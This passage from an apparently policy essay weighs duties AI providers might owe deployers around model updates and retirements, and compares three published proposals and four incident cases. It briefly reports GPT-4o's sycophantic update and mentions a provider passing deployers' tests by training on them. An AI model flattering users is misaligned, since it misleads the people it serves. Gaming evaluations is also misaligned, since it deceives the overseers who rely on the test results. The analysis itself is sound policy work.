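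**Notices that describe behaviour.** A useful notice would give measured differences, such as how often the new version refuses medical questions or how long its replies are. The provider would pay to test both versions. The easiest evasion is to choose a flattering measure. Facchini's results for DeepSeek show how misleading one could be:

| Advantage of founders from elite universities | Older model | Successor |
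|---|---|---|
| Extra money, among founders who received any | €30,435 | €9,403 |
| Extra chance of receiving money | 7 percentage points | 33 percentage points |

A notice that gave only the first row would be accurate, but it would suggest that DeepSeek had greatly reduced the bias, when it had mostly moved to the decision whether to invest at all.

**Early access for testing.** Early access lets deployers test a new version while the provider can still change it in response to what they find. An overlap begins only when the new version comes out. The provider would pay for machines and support and risk leaks of an unreleased model, while deployers would pay for their own testing. A provider could technically comply by inviting only its largest customers, or by sharing a nearly finished version and then retraining it. In the second case, the clinic would gain little because its patients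 would never use the version it tested.

Providers could run deployers' own tests on each new version before releasing it. Each deployer would supply a set of questions and a marking scheme. If 1,000 deployers each supplied 3,000 conversations, at two cents a conversation, one round would cost $60,000. A large provider could easily absorb that or charge each deployer $60. Marking is the expensive part, and the clinic would still need its own clinicians to read the replies.

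The provider could pass a deployer's tests by training its model on them. Abraham and Bucknall raise this problem for any fixed set of tests, and suggest changing the questions regularly or having qualified outsiders keep some of them secret. Providers may also not want the results, because after seeing its new model fail a clinic's test, a company would find it harder to claim that it hadn't known about the problem. OpenAI moved away from supporting re-assessment in 2026, when it closed its tools for running customers' tests.

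**Paid extended access.** OpenAI's reserved capacity for retired models is one form of this. The cost depends heavily on how many customers share it. Suppose that one copy of an old model needs eight chips, at $3 an hour each. Keeping it running for the clinic's 98 days would cost

98 × 24 × 8 × $3 ≈ $56,000

The clinic couldn't justify that cost alone, but 100 deployers sharing the machines would pay about $560 each. The largest models need far more chips. A provider could evade the duty by setting a high minimum purchase, so a rule would have to let small deployers buy a share.

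Under **an emergency exception with notice afterwards**, the provider could change or withdraw a model at once to prevent serious harm, but would then have to report what it did, when, and which requests it affected. The provider would pay to keep those records, and deployers would bear the cost of the interruption. A provider could try to evade the rule by calling an ordinary retirement an emergency. OpenAI gave no reason for its short notice on GPT-4.1. Under a binding rule, it would have to give one, and a regulator could check whether it was true.

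### Three published proposals

The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* would match the amount of checking to the kind of update. Updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would need a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and changes to developers' tools would get a simplified assessment or none, and policy should encourage updates that improve safety. The think tank asks developers and policymakers to take three steps:

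1. Set clear thresholds for when an update needs a new risk assessment, based on a classification of updates.
2. Establish standard documentation for all model changes and publish it.
3. Monitor how updates affect models' behaviour over time.

The think tank credits updates with large gains and doesn't want to discourage them. In its sample, updated models scored 10.2% higher on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning than at their first release. But it worries that one bad update could break many products at once, and compares this with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers.

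The weakness is that somebody has to classify an update before assessing it. OpenAI expected its sycophantic GPT-4o update to have subtle effects, and might well have called it a minor improvement. A stricter filter would count as a safety improvement even if it blocked a patient's message about an overdose. The Future Society recognises that defining and measuring changes is the hard part. But if a wrong classification exempts an update from assessment, users may be the first to discover the mistake.

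Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each of which would require a different response from the provider:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full; its legal classification may also need review |
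| Drift | A large enough change in replies to a big, fixed set of prompts, such as more badly formatted output | Update the documentation |
| Component | Any change to system prompts, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budgets or the way the model divides text into tokens | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

The component trigger would probably help the clinic most, because it applies whether or not the provider expects the change to matter. But it could produce entries every day.

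The other two triggers depend on thresholds, which Abraham and Bucknall offer only as illustrations. They don't try to settle which behaviours matter or how much change is too much. A drift trigger might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy if the test prompts had included some written as if by people looking for approval. Neither trigger would reliably catch a rise in unsafe medical advice from 1 in 1,000 urgent conversations to 1 in 500, because a general set of prompts would contain too few urgent conversations.

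Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the scheme because it would raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and reduce their freedom. They reply that aircraft, drug and medical device makers already work under formal rules about product changes. Their proposal fits hosted models best, since many companies may modify a model whose weights are public. It also wouldn't remove contract terms that discourage outside testing, so they pair it with their safe harbour for benchmarking.

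O'Brien and colleagues start from the opposite problem, a model so dangerous that its developer has to restrict it quickly. Their examples include a model that helps somebody design a pathogen. They describe five kinds of restriction:

- blocking particular users, or allowing only approved ones
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing or filtering some of its abilities
- prohibiting some uses
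- shutting it down.

The company would prepare by setting thresholds for action and deciding who has the authority to act. It would then monitor the model, restrict it if needed, and afterwards repair it and review what went wrong. The proposal is useful to deployers because it plans for the people who depend on the model. The company and its safety-critical customers would agree in advance on fallbacks, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, and write them into the contract. During an incident, an approved list could let these customers keep access when others lose it. The company would contact them first and consider refunds or credits.

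O'Brien and colleagues count mental-health apps among the safety-critical customers, so NEDA and the clinic might both have qualified. But the provider has to know who these customers are, and it might not know about a clinic that bought its chatbot from a software supplier. An earlier model is also a safe fallback only if the clinic has tested it.

The list of approved customers doesn't work for every danger. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company shuts out even approved customers because attackers could take over their accounts. They also worry that a cautious company would lose business to competitors that left similar models running. They suggest that AI companies might pool some of these losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs.

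A provider could avoid the other duties by prohibiting all high-stakes uses, which is one of the listed restrictions. It would then have no safety-critical customers to protect, at least on paper. OpenAI's disclaimer about medical use could serve that purpose.

None of the three proposals would guarantee the clinic ten weeks with both versions available. The Future Society, like Abraham and Bucknall, mainly wants providers to assess and disclose changes, while O'Brien and colleagues mainly want them to manage emergencies. Neither aim covers the ordinary retirement of a model that works well, although it is the change a deployer is most certain to face.

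### Which duties would have helped?

The table applies the seven duties to four cases from 2022 to 2026. The GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT users, so that column covers a hypothetical deployer whose product had received it.

| Duty | Tessa's upgrade | GPT-4o's sycophancy | Anthropic's serving faults | Gemini routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers | Yes, if NEDA checked them | Partly: would show when the version changed | Only if they covered servers and settings | Yes: software could reject the substitute |
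| Minimum overlap | Yes | Yes, for deployers who stayed on the old version | No | Yes |
| Notice of behaviour | Yes: Tessa would write its own answers | Little: OpenAI had not measured sycophancy | No | Partly |
| Early access | Yes, if the original researchers tested it | Possibly | No | Yes, if it came early enough |
| Deployers' own tests | Probably | Possibly | Only if repeated on the live service | Partly: would reveal problems but not stop the switch |
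| Paid extended access | Unlikely: NEDA paid nothing for the service | No: OpenAI soon restored the old version | No | Yes |
| Emergency exception and later notice | No: the upgrade was not an emergency | Yes: a quick rollback and a full report | Yes: a list of affected requests | No |

For Tessa, notice of the change, one of the least demanding duties, might have been enough. NEDA's chief executive said that NEDA would have refused the change if Cass had told it that the chatbot would start to compose its own answers. In the Gemini cases, deployers needed time more than information, because Google published where it would send requests. The GPT-4o case is harder, because early access would have helped only if a deployer's test included users who wanted approval.

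To list the requests affected by its serving faults, Anthropic would have needed to start recording, before the faults began, which server handled each request.

### Contract or regulation?

A contract can fit the deployer's needs. The clinic and its provider could agree on 98 days, a named contact and tests of urgent conversations, while a recipe app could accept automatic routing in return for a lower price. The parties could also change these terms faster than a legislature could amend a law. But the clinic first has to get the provider to agree to the terms, and then enforce them against a company that limits its liability to a year's fees.

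Regulation gives deployers that can't bargain the same minimum support. It can also catch evasions that a single customer would never discover, such as by giving an auditor access to routing records. But regulators might write the wrong measure into the rules. For example, DeepSeek's successor would have looked much fairer under a rule that counted only the money given to successful founders.

Facchini would combine regulation with contracts. Regulators could require a new audit when a provider announces a retirement, and contracts would provide the notice and stability that make the audit possible. The written agreements under the EU's AI Act could include such terms.

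The required notice period shouldn't be the same for every company. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, gives two to three weeks' notice before it removes a model and as little as three days before it redirects requests, according to Facchini. That is too short for the clinic, but a deployer can run the same weights on another host. Customers of a proprietary model usually can't, so its provider should have to give them a longer overlap between the old and new models.

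Small deployers need a legal minimum more than large ones do. A hospital chain can employ its own testers, pay for reserved machines and phone the provider's staff. A small clinic also has patients with chest pain, but it has none of these advantages. However, if every small customer could demand ten weeks, the provider would have to keep old models running for thousands of deployers who never test anything.

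A registration scheme could deal with both problems. A deployer of any size could register a safety-critical product, name a contact and state how long its re-assessment takes. It would have to show afterwards that it had done the re-assessment. In return, the provider would keep the old version available for that long, up to a legal maximum. If the deployer missed the deadline, its requests would return an error instead of another model's answer. Providers might respond by refusing registered customers or charging them far more, so the scheme would need limits on both.
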